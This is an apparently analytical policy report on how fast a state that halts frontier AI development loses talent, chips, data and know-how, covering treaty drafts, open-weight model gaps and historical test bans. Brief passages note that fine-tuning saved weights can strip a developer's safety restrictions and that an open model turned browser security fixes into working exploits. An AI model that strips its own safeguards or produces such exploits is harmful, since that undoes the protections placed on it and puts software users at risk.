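Developers take most of their training text from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a free archive that publishes a new collection of pages about once a month. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, note that filtered versions of Common Crawl made up over 80 percent of the training text for GPT-3 and Llama. A state that kept no text could download these collections later, so its loss would depend on how much text was missing from them by then.

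Many of the original pages would be gone. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) tested about a million addresses from Common Crawl's records in October 2023. Of the pages from 2023, 8 percent no longer worked, compared with 22 percent of those from 2021 and 38 percent of those from 2013. Most of the loss comes early, at roughly 10 percent a year over the first two years but less than 5 percent a year over ten.

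Archives make up for much of this loss. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked a larger set of 5.4 million addresses from the same research against the Wayback Machine, its public store of old pages. About 26 percent were dead, but the Wayback Machine had copies of most of these, so only one address in ten was neither live nor archived. The Internet Archive has imported some of Common Crawl's recent data, which makes its record for those years look better than it otherwise would. This hardly matters to a state, because the text is available either way. A state does lose pages that no archive collected, but its rivals can't train on them either unless they made their own copies.

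Sites closing to AI crawlers are a bigger obstacle. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. In September 2025, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 10.6 percent of the million most visited sites fully blocked OpenAI's crawler and 9.5 percent blocked Common Crawl's. A quarter of the top thousand sites blocked OpenAI's, as did 55 percent of news outlets with a reputation for factual reporting. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new way of licensing web content, reports that in the year to April 2024 the share of text under such restrictions rose from almost nothing to more than a quarter on the most actively maintained sites in common training collections.

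Ordinary sites are much more open. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany and found that between 0.7 and 3.8 percent opted out of AI training. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, more than 70 percent of these opt-outs came from the default settings of companies that host or build sites, so a few companies could close or reopen many thousands of sites by changing a setting. The opt-out rates are somewhat too low, because Lawenda's lists of sites came from Common Crawl and left out those that had already blocked it. In a random sample of all Slovak domains, 4.3 percent opted out.

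These closures make old collections more valuable. FineWeb-Edu is an open collection of text chosen for its educational quality. Of the text in it that Common Crawl gathered before 2024, more than 20 percent came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those same pages. A state that saved this text in 2023 still has it, but a newcomer that respects the owners' wishes cannot collect it from those pages. However, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no fall in the average educational quality of newer collections.

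Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and a government determined to restart frontier AI could ignore it or change the law for its own project. Private licensing deals would be harder to replace. The Washington Post, Le Monde and several other papers allow OpenAI's crawlers under such deals but block those of its competitors. Laboratories that gave up frontier AI would have little reason to keep paying for these licences and would have to negotiate new ones if they resumed.

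### What old text costs a model

A model trained on old text does worse on newer material, but the measured loss is small. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on news, tweets and scientific papers of known date, and tested it on material from different years. Scores fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the web text and the test material, and fine-tuning on up-to-date examples did not remove the loss. At that rate, a model trained on a five-year-old collection would score about two points lower.

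The same experiments found that out-of-date fine-tuning examples reduced performance seven times as much, by 2.8 points a year. This is fairly good news for a returning state, because fine-tuning needs far less data than the main stage of training, and that data is easier to renew. The results may understate the problem for frontier models, which are hundreds of times larger than any in the experiments. Longpre and colleagues found that old web text had almost no effect on models with 20 million parameters, so sensitivity seems to rise with size. Their tests also don't measure whether a model can write software or carry out research.

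A state can train a model on a mix of old and new text. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on web pages from May 2013, then updated it with each of the next 113 monthly collections, up to July 2024. The model forgot much of what it had learned from the old pages when they updated it only with new ones. With a fixed share of older text mixed in, it predicted text from the whole period nearly as well as a series of models trained from scratch every two years, while using 2.6 times less computation.

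Old text helped most in stable subjects such as mathematics. It made the model worse at fast-changing ones, including programming questions and the documentation of PyTorch, the software most developers use to train models. An old collection would therefore be least reliable on the tools a returning team especially needs to understand.

### Feedback, user records and practice tasks

Later stages of training use data that no public archive holds. One kind is human feedback, which is people's judgements of a model's answers, such as which of two replies is better. Old judgements stay valid, but they concern one model's mistakes, and a new model will make different ones. The state can hire people to judge the new model's answers within weeks, so it loses little by having stopped. Specialists who can find errors in advanced mathematics or medicine are scarcer and more expensive.

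Records of what users ask, where they correct the model and when they give up are much harder to replace. A state stops collecting them the day it withdraws its frontier product, and it cannot collect the missing years later. Money alone isn't enough to resume collection, because people have to choose the state's product over a foreign one. A civilian AI industry would still collect some of these records. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models, by volume of text, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, are open-weight. A domestic company could therefore serve a foreign open-weight model and still learn what its customers want. It would learn less about the hardest requests, which customers are more likely to send to the best closed models.

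Reinforcement-learning tasks and their checkers are ordinary files and keep perfectly. They lose value when models become too good at them. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p. The variance of its results is then

p(1 − p)

which is 0.25 if it succeeds half the time and about 0.01 if it succeeds 99 percent of the time. Training works by comparing successful attempts with failures, so a task that a model almost always solves gives it almost nothing to learn from.

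Training tasks can quickly become too easy to improve the best models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared five current models. All five scored between 97 and 100 percent on a set of advanced school mathematics problems from 2025, and between 42 and 80 percent on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Training tasks as easy as those mathematics problems would no longer help a frontier laboratory, but they would still help a state that had to train a new model from scratch, because they would be hard for that model at first. Old tasks can therefore bring a model most of the way back to the old frontier, but going further requires new ones.

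### What developers write down

Frontier companies rarely disclose enough about their newest models for outsiders to repeat their work. Epoch AI's May 2026 database gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and marks its GPT-5 entry as speculative. It has firmer figures for several open-weight models, including about 4.2 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5.

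Developers of open-weight models disclose more, but not everything. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the full description of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Fuller releases tend to come from public institutions. A Swiss consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, much as the Abu Dhabi team did.

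When the instructions are complete, other people can follow them. Longpre and colleagues rebuilt C4, a collection based on Common Crawl pages from 2019, for three other years. Li and colleagues used the published scripts of a different project, DataComp-LM, to extend its collection by a year and a half. Training their seven models from scratch on the resulting data took about 2 × 10^22 operations in total. At the chip speed and October rental price used earlier, that is around 14,500 hours on an H100, or $40,000. However, both teams were practising researchers, and the models were small.

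A similar calculation gives a rough price for repeating the largest Abu Dhabi run. Its 2 × 10^24 operations would take 1.4 million H100-hours, or $3.8 million in rent. The true cost would be higher, because this figure leaves out failed attempts, preparatory experiments and all later stages, but a state with a capable team could still easily afford it. The resulting model would be good by the standards of its time but well short of the frontier.

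Even published results can depend on details that are easy to miss. When CAISI tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, it used the developer's instruction telling the model how to format its answers. Without it, scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower. Z.ai had published the wording, but a returning team would have to find many such details by experiment if nobody had written them down.

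Written methods are most useful to a state that only wants to match older models. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell about 50-fold in roughly two years among the major developers. They attribute the fall equally to shared progress and to each company's private methods. If each accounts for half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, a state working only from public knowledge would need about a seventh of the original compute, while the best private developer would need a fiftieth. The state would need more than a seventh if part of the gain came from training on larger models' output.

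### What a state can do with saved weights

A state that has a copy of a model's weights can run the model without anyone's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores, which confirmed that the copy worked as it should. A large model needs one or more servers, but smaller models need much less hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

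Running a model well takes some skill too. In Mozilla's survey of professional developers, companies were 12 percentage points less likely to bring open models into regular use than closed ones, and those that gave up on open models mostly blamed the work of operating them. A state that wants to rely on stored weights should therefore keep a few people running them.

The state can also fine-tune a saved model on its own data, for example so that it works in the national language or follows the conventions of an old codebase. This takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model. Fine-tuning can also remove the developer's restrictions, as CAISI points out.

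The state can train smaller models on the saved model's answers, as DeepSeek did with R1. This process, called distillation, is less useful for surpassing the saved model, since the answers contain only what that model could do. British and American government testers found Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, far behind the leading US models at attacking software, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. If so, a distilled model can score close to its teacher on common tests but lack abilities that the teacher's answers did not cover.

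Finally, developers can train a saved model further, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments. This saves the compute already used to train it, but that compute becomes a smaller share of the total as frontier training runs grow. Kimi K2.5 took about 9 percent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. If a frontier run used ten times as much compute as GPT-5, starting from Kimi K2.5 would save less than 1 percent of it. The old design also limits the new model, because developers cannot easily change the number or arrangement of a model's parameters after training.

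### How far open-weight models are behind

If other countries keep developing AI, the state's saved models soon lose their special value, because developers elsewhere publish weights that are just as good. How soon depends on the gap between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, using an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

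Other measurements give longer gaps, particularly for computer security skills. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index of security tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave models 70 narrow security tasks and found a smaller gap, which had been 6 to 10 months in 2025.

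| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Broad index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka | Broad index, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Broad index, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | Open models generally | 4.4 |
| CAISI | Broad set of tests, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
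| CAISI | Broad set of tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| AISI | Narrow security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Barry | Security index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model is not significantly better, which gives an average lag of four months. If the open-weight model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the average lag is six months.

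The gap also depends on whether developers have seen the test. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on CAISI's private program-rewriting test it scored 42 percent, compared with 61 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The longer estimates of the gap are therefore probably more accurate for demanding work.

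A state that renounces frontier AI while others continue can expect a model as good as its own last one to be free to download within about three to eight months. After that, the state gains very little from preserving its own weights or keeping them secret. If all states stop together, nobody publishes better weights, and a saved frontier model remains valuable for as long as the halt lasts.

### AI systems in place of engineers

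Saved weights might be most useful for doing some of the work of people who have left. A state that can still run a strong model can keep using it for programming as its own programmers emigrate, retire or lose practice.

AI agents can already do much skilled software work. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla puts this at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and estimates that open-weight models reach the same level four to five months later. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Few programmers have the expertise to do this, and anyone can download the model.

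Research engineering also involves choosing experiments and deciding what to make of the results, which these tests hardly touch. They show that agents can finish difficult jobs when a program can check the outcome. In that case, a moderate success rate is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

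If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, four independent attempts give a 94 percent chance that at least one succeeds. An agent could try repeatedly to repair old training software, move it to new chips or find a known bug, because a failed attempt costs a few dollars and the engineers can see that it failed.

A full-size training run is different because each attempt is expensive, at least $3.8 million for the Abu Dhabi run, and a fault like the one in SmolLM3 can go unnoticed for days. Even if AI agents took over much of the programming, a returning team would still need people to decide when to commit most of its compute, unless a model could learn that judgement.

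### Extracting what experts cannot explain

Weapons designers could not put their judgement into a textbook, but a language model might infer it from enough examples of their decisions. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on mathematics tutors.

Cho and colleagues started with 700 recorded exchanges between tutors and primary-school pupils. Each exchange ended with a pupil's mistake and came with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. An earlier team had interviewed four experts and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho's team gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to write its own guide to how experts think. They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, gave them different guides or none, and asked each person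 to reply to five pupils' mistakes. The final sample was 456 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10.

| Guide the novices received | Average score below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' own explanation | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing exchanges | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide, based on the exchanges | −0.09 |

Novices given the guide based on real exchanges did about as well as the experts, and significantly better than novices given the experts' explanation. The improvement came from the exchanges, since the guide GPT-4o wrote without them was no better than the experts' explanation.

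The gain was mostly in tone. Scores combined how useful a reply was with how caring it was, and novices who used GPT-4o's guide wrote significantly more caring replies than those who used the experts' guide, but not significantly more useful ones. The first step in GPT-4o's guide was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60 percent of their replies began that way. GPT-4o also graded the replies. Its rankings agreed fairly well with those of experienced human tutors overall, but only moderately on usefulness, which is all that matters to an engineer deciding whether to stop a training run.

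The method also has conditions that AI laboratories would partly meet, but not fully. Guides that GPT-4o wrote from only one to three exchanges gave poor and unstable results. A laboratory's logs and messages record hundreds of small decisions, such as how far back to go after a loss spike, but the laboratory decides how to design its largest model perhaps once or twice a year. A model could therefore learn the routine judgements much more easily than the rare ones. Model quality also mattered. When the researchers repeated the experiment on generated replies with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, its guides did not improve the replies at all.

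Still, the experiment points to a low-effort way for a state to reduce its losses. Before the engineers leave, the state can save their messages, code reviews and experiment records, along with the outcomes, without asking anyone to explain their reasoning. Later models may extract more from this archive than today's can. The archive can't be recreated once the engineers have left and their employers have deleted the messages.

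### Models the state may not be able to use

All of this assumes that the state can get a good model when it needs one, but the best models may be unavailable to it. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable systems for safety or competitive reasons, so the measured gap between open and closed models excludes those systems. A rival laboratory could then speed up its own research with much better AI agents than any available to a returning state.

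Access through a foreign company's servers has the same weakness as rented compute. The company can see what the state is working on and can refuse to help with a new frontier programme, by choice or on its government's orders. Open-weight models avoid this problem once the state has downloaded them, but nobody is obliged to publish the next one. Seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten came from China. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the gap on Raschka's index would immediately grow from three months to six. Mozilla reports that Washington also debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

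An agreement could go further by requiring states to delete or surrender models. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which allows the use of existing models, would presumably prohibit having an AI agent research better training methods. A state's best substitute for its lost engineers might then be a model it could use for almost anything except their former work. The state could still use the model for that work once it decided to restart, provided it already had the weights and had kept enough chips running to use them.

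## What agreement terms and state policy do to the rates

A state partly chooses how fast it loses its latent capability, both through its own policies, such as whether to replace failed chips or give idle engineers other AI work, and through the agreement it signs. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has detailed rules on chips, training and research, which would affect a party's talent, compute, data and know-how very differently.

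### Chips under the draft treaty

Each party would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of clusters below 1,000 H100s would have to move them to shared sites. The owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. The ban would begin at 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s running at half their maximum speed in low-precision arithmetic could reach that threshold in under three hours, while 16 would need two years. A party with a large civilian cluster would therefore still have the hardware for a prohibited run, but inspectors would monitor its use.

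Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so the treaty's technical body could require slow ones. A state returning to frontier training would then have to rewire its clusters, which is far quicker than replacing them. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

A clause on broken hardware would make maintenance harder. It would count defective chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and would require owners to get permission to salvage parts. On a strict reading, technicians could no longer freely combine broken servers into working ones, and combining them is the cheapest way to keep an ageing cluster running.

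The rules on chip production would help more than this clause hurts. The United States and China, as the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, could limit how many AI chips the world makes, but the limits should still let parties replace ageing chips and expand modestly. The draft also restricts research into faster chips. A party that replaced its failed chips would keep the same amount of compute, and its share of the world total would fall slowly. If rivals kept buying at today's rate, that share would fall by about 60 percent a year.

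How a state leaves the treaty would affect its compute far more than how many years it had been a party. The treaty has no end date, and withdrawal requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the state would have to send its large clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable. If it followed these rules, it would leave with almost no compute, however well it had maintained its chips. If it expelled the inspectors instead, it would have immediate use of all its compute, though other parties could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force.

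Scher and colleagues also consider stronger measures, such as switches that let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several parties renew their licences. Other parties could then cut off a state's access to chips it owns, which is already the main weakness of rented chips. If parties instead dismantled all AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft leaves this out because it would also end the civilian use of AI, and because Scher and colleagues think inspectors can monitor the chips well enough.

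### Practice under the training and research limits

A cap of 10^24 operations allows serious practice in training large models. The largest Abu Dhabi run used about twice that much compute, so a team under the cap could train the same model on a little less than half as much text. The team would use similar software on a large cluster and run into many of the same faults.

However, for any run above 10^22 operations, the draft would also require the developer to hand over its code and data for review, get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and use only methods on an approved list. Engineers could practice what they already knew, but could not test an unlisted idea at a scale where they might learn from its failure.

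Models that predate the treaty have a separate limit of 10^23 operations for all further training. For the largest Abu Dhabi model, that would cover about 700 billion tokens, or 5 percent of the text in its original run. A state could adapt such a model to a language or an industry but could not turn it into a new-generation model. Distillation would be easier, because training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers, roughly as DeepSeek did, takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a tenth of the amount that needs approval.

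Saved weights would also remain usable. The draft has no article on stored data or old weights. A party could keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, and their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory is enough to run a model with several hundred billion parameters. A state that gave up all its larger clusters could therefore still use a strong AI system.

The research rules would do the most damage to know-how. Parties could not fund, teach or publish research on better methods for training general models, ways of training across scattered sites, or improvements in AI chips. Students could presumably still learn the methods of 2026, but they could not learn by working on unsolved problems in these fields, so the state would struggle to replace the researchers who left.

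Scher and colleagues accept this cost because better methods weaken a compute cap, and they estimate that methods improve threefold a year. Without a research ban, regulators would have to tighten every limit at the same rate to hold capabilities constant, and the 16-chip limit would fall below a single H100 within three years. If the ban worked, former researchers would forget more quickly, but whatever they remembered would still be current.

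These rules would cover relatively few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical. The treaty would allow interviews with former researchers and checks on where they work. A government could use the resulting records to find them if it decided to restart frontier AI development.

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal, and the technical body could approve runs above the cap for some of this research. Many former frontier engineers would probably move into this work. A few large approved runs would do more to preserve their experience than anything else in the draft, so a state that wanted to slow its losses would have good reason to ask for exemptions.

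### What an expected end date changes

Finke's paper of July 2026 proposes very different exit terms. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the parties had not agreed on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke includes this clause mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would leave it out if no outsider could.

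An end date gives employers a reason to keep people they can't fully use. In a simple model, a company keeps an idle engineer if

c × T < p × R

where c is the monthly cost of keeping her, after subtracting what her other work earns, T is the number of months until the ban should end, p is the probability that it really does, and R is the cost of replacing her later. For a six-month ban that is 90 percent likely to end on time, she is worth keeping if a replacement would cost more than about seven months of her pay. For a five-year ban with an even chance of renewal, the replacement would have to cost more than ten years of her pay. If civilian work covers 90 percent of her cost, this falls to one year.

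A five-year term would therefore do little to keep researchers in place unless they had other useful work. Its effect would grow as the end approached and T shrank, and companies that had dismissed engineers in the first year might start hiring in the fourth. Finke expects developers who are confident of expiry to use the remaining time to prepare, and thinks the agreement might need extra limits on that preparation. The end date matters less for chips, because a company can wait until the last year and buy the newest model, which it can't do with five years of experience.

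The 2010 US ban on deepwater drilling shows how companies behave when they expect a short interruption. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April, the government suspended most new deepwater drilling for six months. Nearly two months later, 31 of the 33 rigs were still in the Gulf, according to Offshore's *Gulf of Mexico*. Companies used the time for repairs or kept skilled crews because they expected to drill again (WBUR 2010). An interagency government report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), put the temporary loss at 8,000 to 12,000 jobs across the Gulf Coast. An earlier official estimate was 23,000. One of the main reasons for the difference was that earlier studies had assumed companies would lay off all their rig workers.

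Even so, the government's report estimated that average employment on the rigs fell by about 2,000, from a workforce of fewer than 10,000 on the affected rigs. More than a fifth of the jobs therefore disappeared, at least for a time, in what should have been an easy case. The administration that published this estimate had also imposed the ban, which was still in force at the time. The House Oversight Committee's *BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2012), a critical staff report, objected that rigs kept leaving and layoffs continued. The government lifted the ban seven weeks early, but many in the industry felt little relief and complained of a "permitorium", so an employer that had planned around the official date could still have waited too long.

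Finke's term is ten times as long, and its end is much less certain. In the first year, an employer would have to plan for frontier training to resume in anywhere from four months to more than seven years.

John F. Kennedy thought this kind of uncertainty made it impossible to keep weapons scientists ready. The Soviet Union had ended the nuclear testing moratorium in September 1961 with more than 40 tests in two months, after preparing in secret. In his address to the nation, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy argued that top scientists would not concentrate on an experiment that might never happen, and that large laboratories could not stay alert while they waited for another country to break its word. He said his government had thoroughly studied staying ready without testing and found it unworkable. He was justifying new atmospheric tests, so he had a reason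 to overstate the difficulty. In January 1963, he postponed underground tests during treaty talks and said the country would stay ready to resume, but he again ruled out an indefinite moratorium (Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

Later experience in the American weapons laboratories fits his view. A 2002 report quoted by the National Academies found that the laboratories had trouble keeping their best technical staff, partly because of uncertainty about the future. It called for clear signals about the programme's direction and long-term commitments to difficult work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that a halt could last for decades. If it does, a commitment to the work itself might matter more than an end date, because few people would wait that long to return to their old jobs, but some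 would stay for good new ones.

### The European proposal for AI latency

Ward-Jackson and McBride's May 2026 proposal comes closest to a programme for slowing these losses, although it has a different purpose. Its five elements are meant to let Europe build a "good enough" model quickly if it suddenly loses access to foreign AI.

- **A permanent laboratory** would distil, fine-tune and repeatedly adapt open-weight models, as Singapore's SEA-LION programme does with Llama and Qwen. This would slow the fading of know-how and help a team absorb new methods, though it would learn more about refining models than about training them from scratch.
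- **Shared computing power and datasets** on European soil would support serious training runs. They would not make chips last longer, but they would remove the risk that a foreign host cuts off access, and regular replacement would slow the relative decline.
- **A pool of talent** would cover every stage from preparing data to safety. This would lower the exit rate, both to foreign laboratories and to unrelated work.
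- **Government purchases of open-source AI**, along with practice in switching suppliers, would give domestic companies steady customers. Fewer engineers would have to change occupation, and more of them would stay used to running models.
- **An agreed trigger**, comparable to NATO's Article 5, would settle in advance what counts as a crisis. It would not slow any loss, but it would shorten the political delay before a restart.

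The plan is for a region behind the frontier. Ward-Jackson and McBride consider the frontier out of Europe's reach and cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take ten years. A state that had renounced frontier AI would be trying to preserve a capability that Europe mostly lacks and would have to build. That state would start with more experience, but the plan would do little to preserve its experience with the very largest training runs, which it stood to lose fastest.

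Europe would break no promise if it built its own model after a supplier cut it off, but a former frontier state with the same laboratory, cluster and trigger would look as if it were planning to break one. The draft treaty would probably let that state do most of the adapting and distilling, but the final step, rapidly building up to a full-scale general model, would violate the treaty if training exceeded 10^24 operations.

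### Three regimes compared

The table compares three versions of renunciation and assumes that all leading states stop together. Nobody has measured erosion under any of these versions, so the rates are inferences. The chip figures have the best support because they draw on failure records. "Surrendered" means the state gives up every cluster above the 16-chip limit.

| Input | Frontier training banned, civilian AI allowed | Large compute also monitored or surrendered | Research also restricted | Basis |
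|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers lost each year | 5–10% | Monitored: 5–10%. Surrendered: 10–15% | 10–20% | Inference from Soviet and Russian departures |
| Know-how lost each year by those who stay | 5–10% | Monitored: 5–10%. Surrendered: 15–25% | 15–25% | Inference, partly from aircraft production |
| Share of new methods absorbed | 80–90% | Monitored: 80–90%. Surrendered: about half | Few new methods to absorb | Inference |
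| Chips lost | 2–5% a year, replaceable | Monitored: 2–5% a year. Surrendered: nearly all at once | Same as the column to the left | Inference from failure records and treaty terms |
| Stored data and weights lost | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none, but limits on use | Inference from storage and treaty terms |

Monitoring alone hardly changes the rates, because engineers can keep working on clusters that inspectors visit. Surrendering the clusters removes the compute immediately and then speeds up the loss of people and skill, since a team with 16 chips can't practise large runs. Research limits affect people even if every chip stays in place. The entries for researchers under a research ban are the least certain. If applied AI work pays well and is interesting, the loss of researchers could be close to that in the first column.

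State policy can affect where a country falls within these ranges. Long contracts for applied work would push the exit rate towards the lower end. Short grants, like those the science centres gave former weapons scientists, would probably reduce it less. Substitute work as demanding as stockpile stewardship would reduce it more, but would be expensive.

### Retention as reassurance and as a threat

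Governments may be more willing to give something up if they know they could get it back. In 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but asked for safeguards. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* called for continued underground testing, better monitoring, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and modern laboratories that would attract and retain scientists. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, Kennedy's assurances on these points helped win over the Senate minority leader, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

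Finke similarly argues for withdrawal clauses because governments may change their minds about AI more quickly than about most subjects. They will therefore prefer an agreement with a plausible exit and are more likely to violate one that leaves them too little freedom. But a state gains little from the right to leave if it no longer has anyone who can train a model.

Safeguards don't guarantee support for a treaty, and they weaken unless governments maintain them. In 1999 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs backed a complete test ban on condition that the safeguards were updated, but the Senate rejected the treaty. In 1976 President Ford had already reduced one safeguard, the promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests, to a "basic capability", because underground tests had proved so useful and prompt readiness was expensive. In 1993 Congress barred spending on it. A government that keeps engineers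 and clusters in reserve for frontier AI should expect similar pressure to cut their funding once the danger seems remote.

Other parties have good reason to dislike the same reserves. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing so quickly in 1961 because it had completed its preparations before the moratorium ended. Scher and colleagues would limit chip production partly to prevent stockpiles that would let a state move fast after leaving an agreement. The Congressional Research Service notes that some supporters of a complete test ban hoped it would lead to disarmament, and could see safeguards for the weapons laboratories as a step in the opposite direction. Each state would like to be able to return to frontier AI faster than the others, but a treaty has to apply the same terms to all of them.

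A state that kept its engineers but gave up its large clusters would have to buy or build new ones before it could resume frontier training, and others would have a chance to notice. The draft treaty does roughly the opposite by leaving the clusters running and dispersing the research. Each party would therefore keep the input that takes longest to build and is quickest to turn back to frontier training. This approach makes sense if the aim is to keep civilian AI available and to control things that inspectors can count.

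## How the inputs combine into a restart time

Researchers, chips, know-how and data erode at different rates, and averaging what remains of them is misleading. Suppose a state keeps 75 percent of its researchers, 77 percent of their know-how and all its data, but surrenders all but 100 of its 100,000 chips. The four shares average 63 percent, yet the state can't train anything close to a frontier model until it gets more chips. Averaging wrongly assumes that plenty of one input, such as researchers, can fully make up for a lack of another, such as chips.

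### Two ways to combine the inputs

Let T, C, K and D be the shares of talent, compute, know-how and data that a state still has. The strictest rule takes the smallest of them:

remaining capability = min(T, C, K, D)

In the example this is 0.1 percent. A more forgiving rule multiplies the shares, after raising each to a power that reflects its importance:

remaining capability = T^(1/6) × C^(1/2) × K^(1/6) × D^(1/6)

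This gives 2.9 percent. The two rules also differ on whether a state can make up for losing one input by adding more of another. If it has lost half its chips and nothing else, the weighted product is 71 percent, and the state could get back to 100 percent by employing eight times as many researchers. Under the weakest-input rule, it stays at 50 percent however many it hires. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses a weighted product to model AI research, with compute as capital and researchers as labour.

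The exponents are rough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the company adds 1 percent more of that input. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so the exponents for talent and know-how add up to a third here. The split of the other two-thirds between compute and data is a guess, because there are very few figures on what laboratories spend on data.

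Economists often use a formula that has both rules as special cases. For compute C and experienced labour L, it is

(wC^r + (1 − w)L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where w is the weight on compute and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. As σ approaches 0 the formula becomes the weakest-input rule, and as it approaches 1 it becomes the weighted product. Above 1, a state could make some progress with one of the two inputs missing altogether.

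### Whether compute can replace researchers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They used 27 company-years of data on staff, pay, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two must be fairly good substitutes, and on this reading they estimated σ at 2.58.

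They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Frontier models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments can't replace each other at all.

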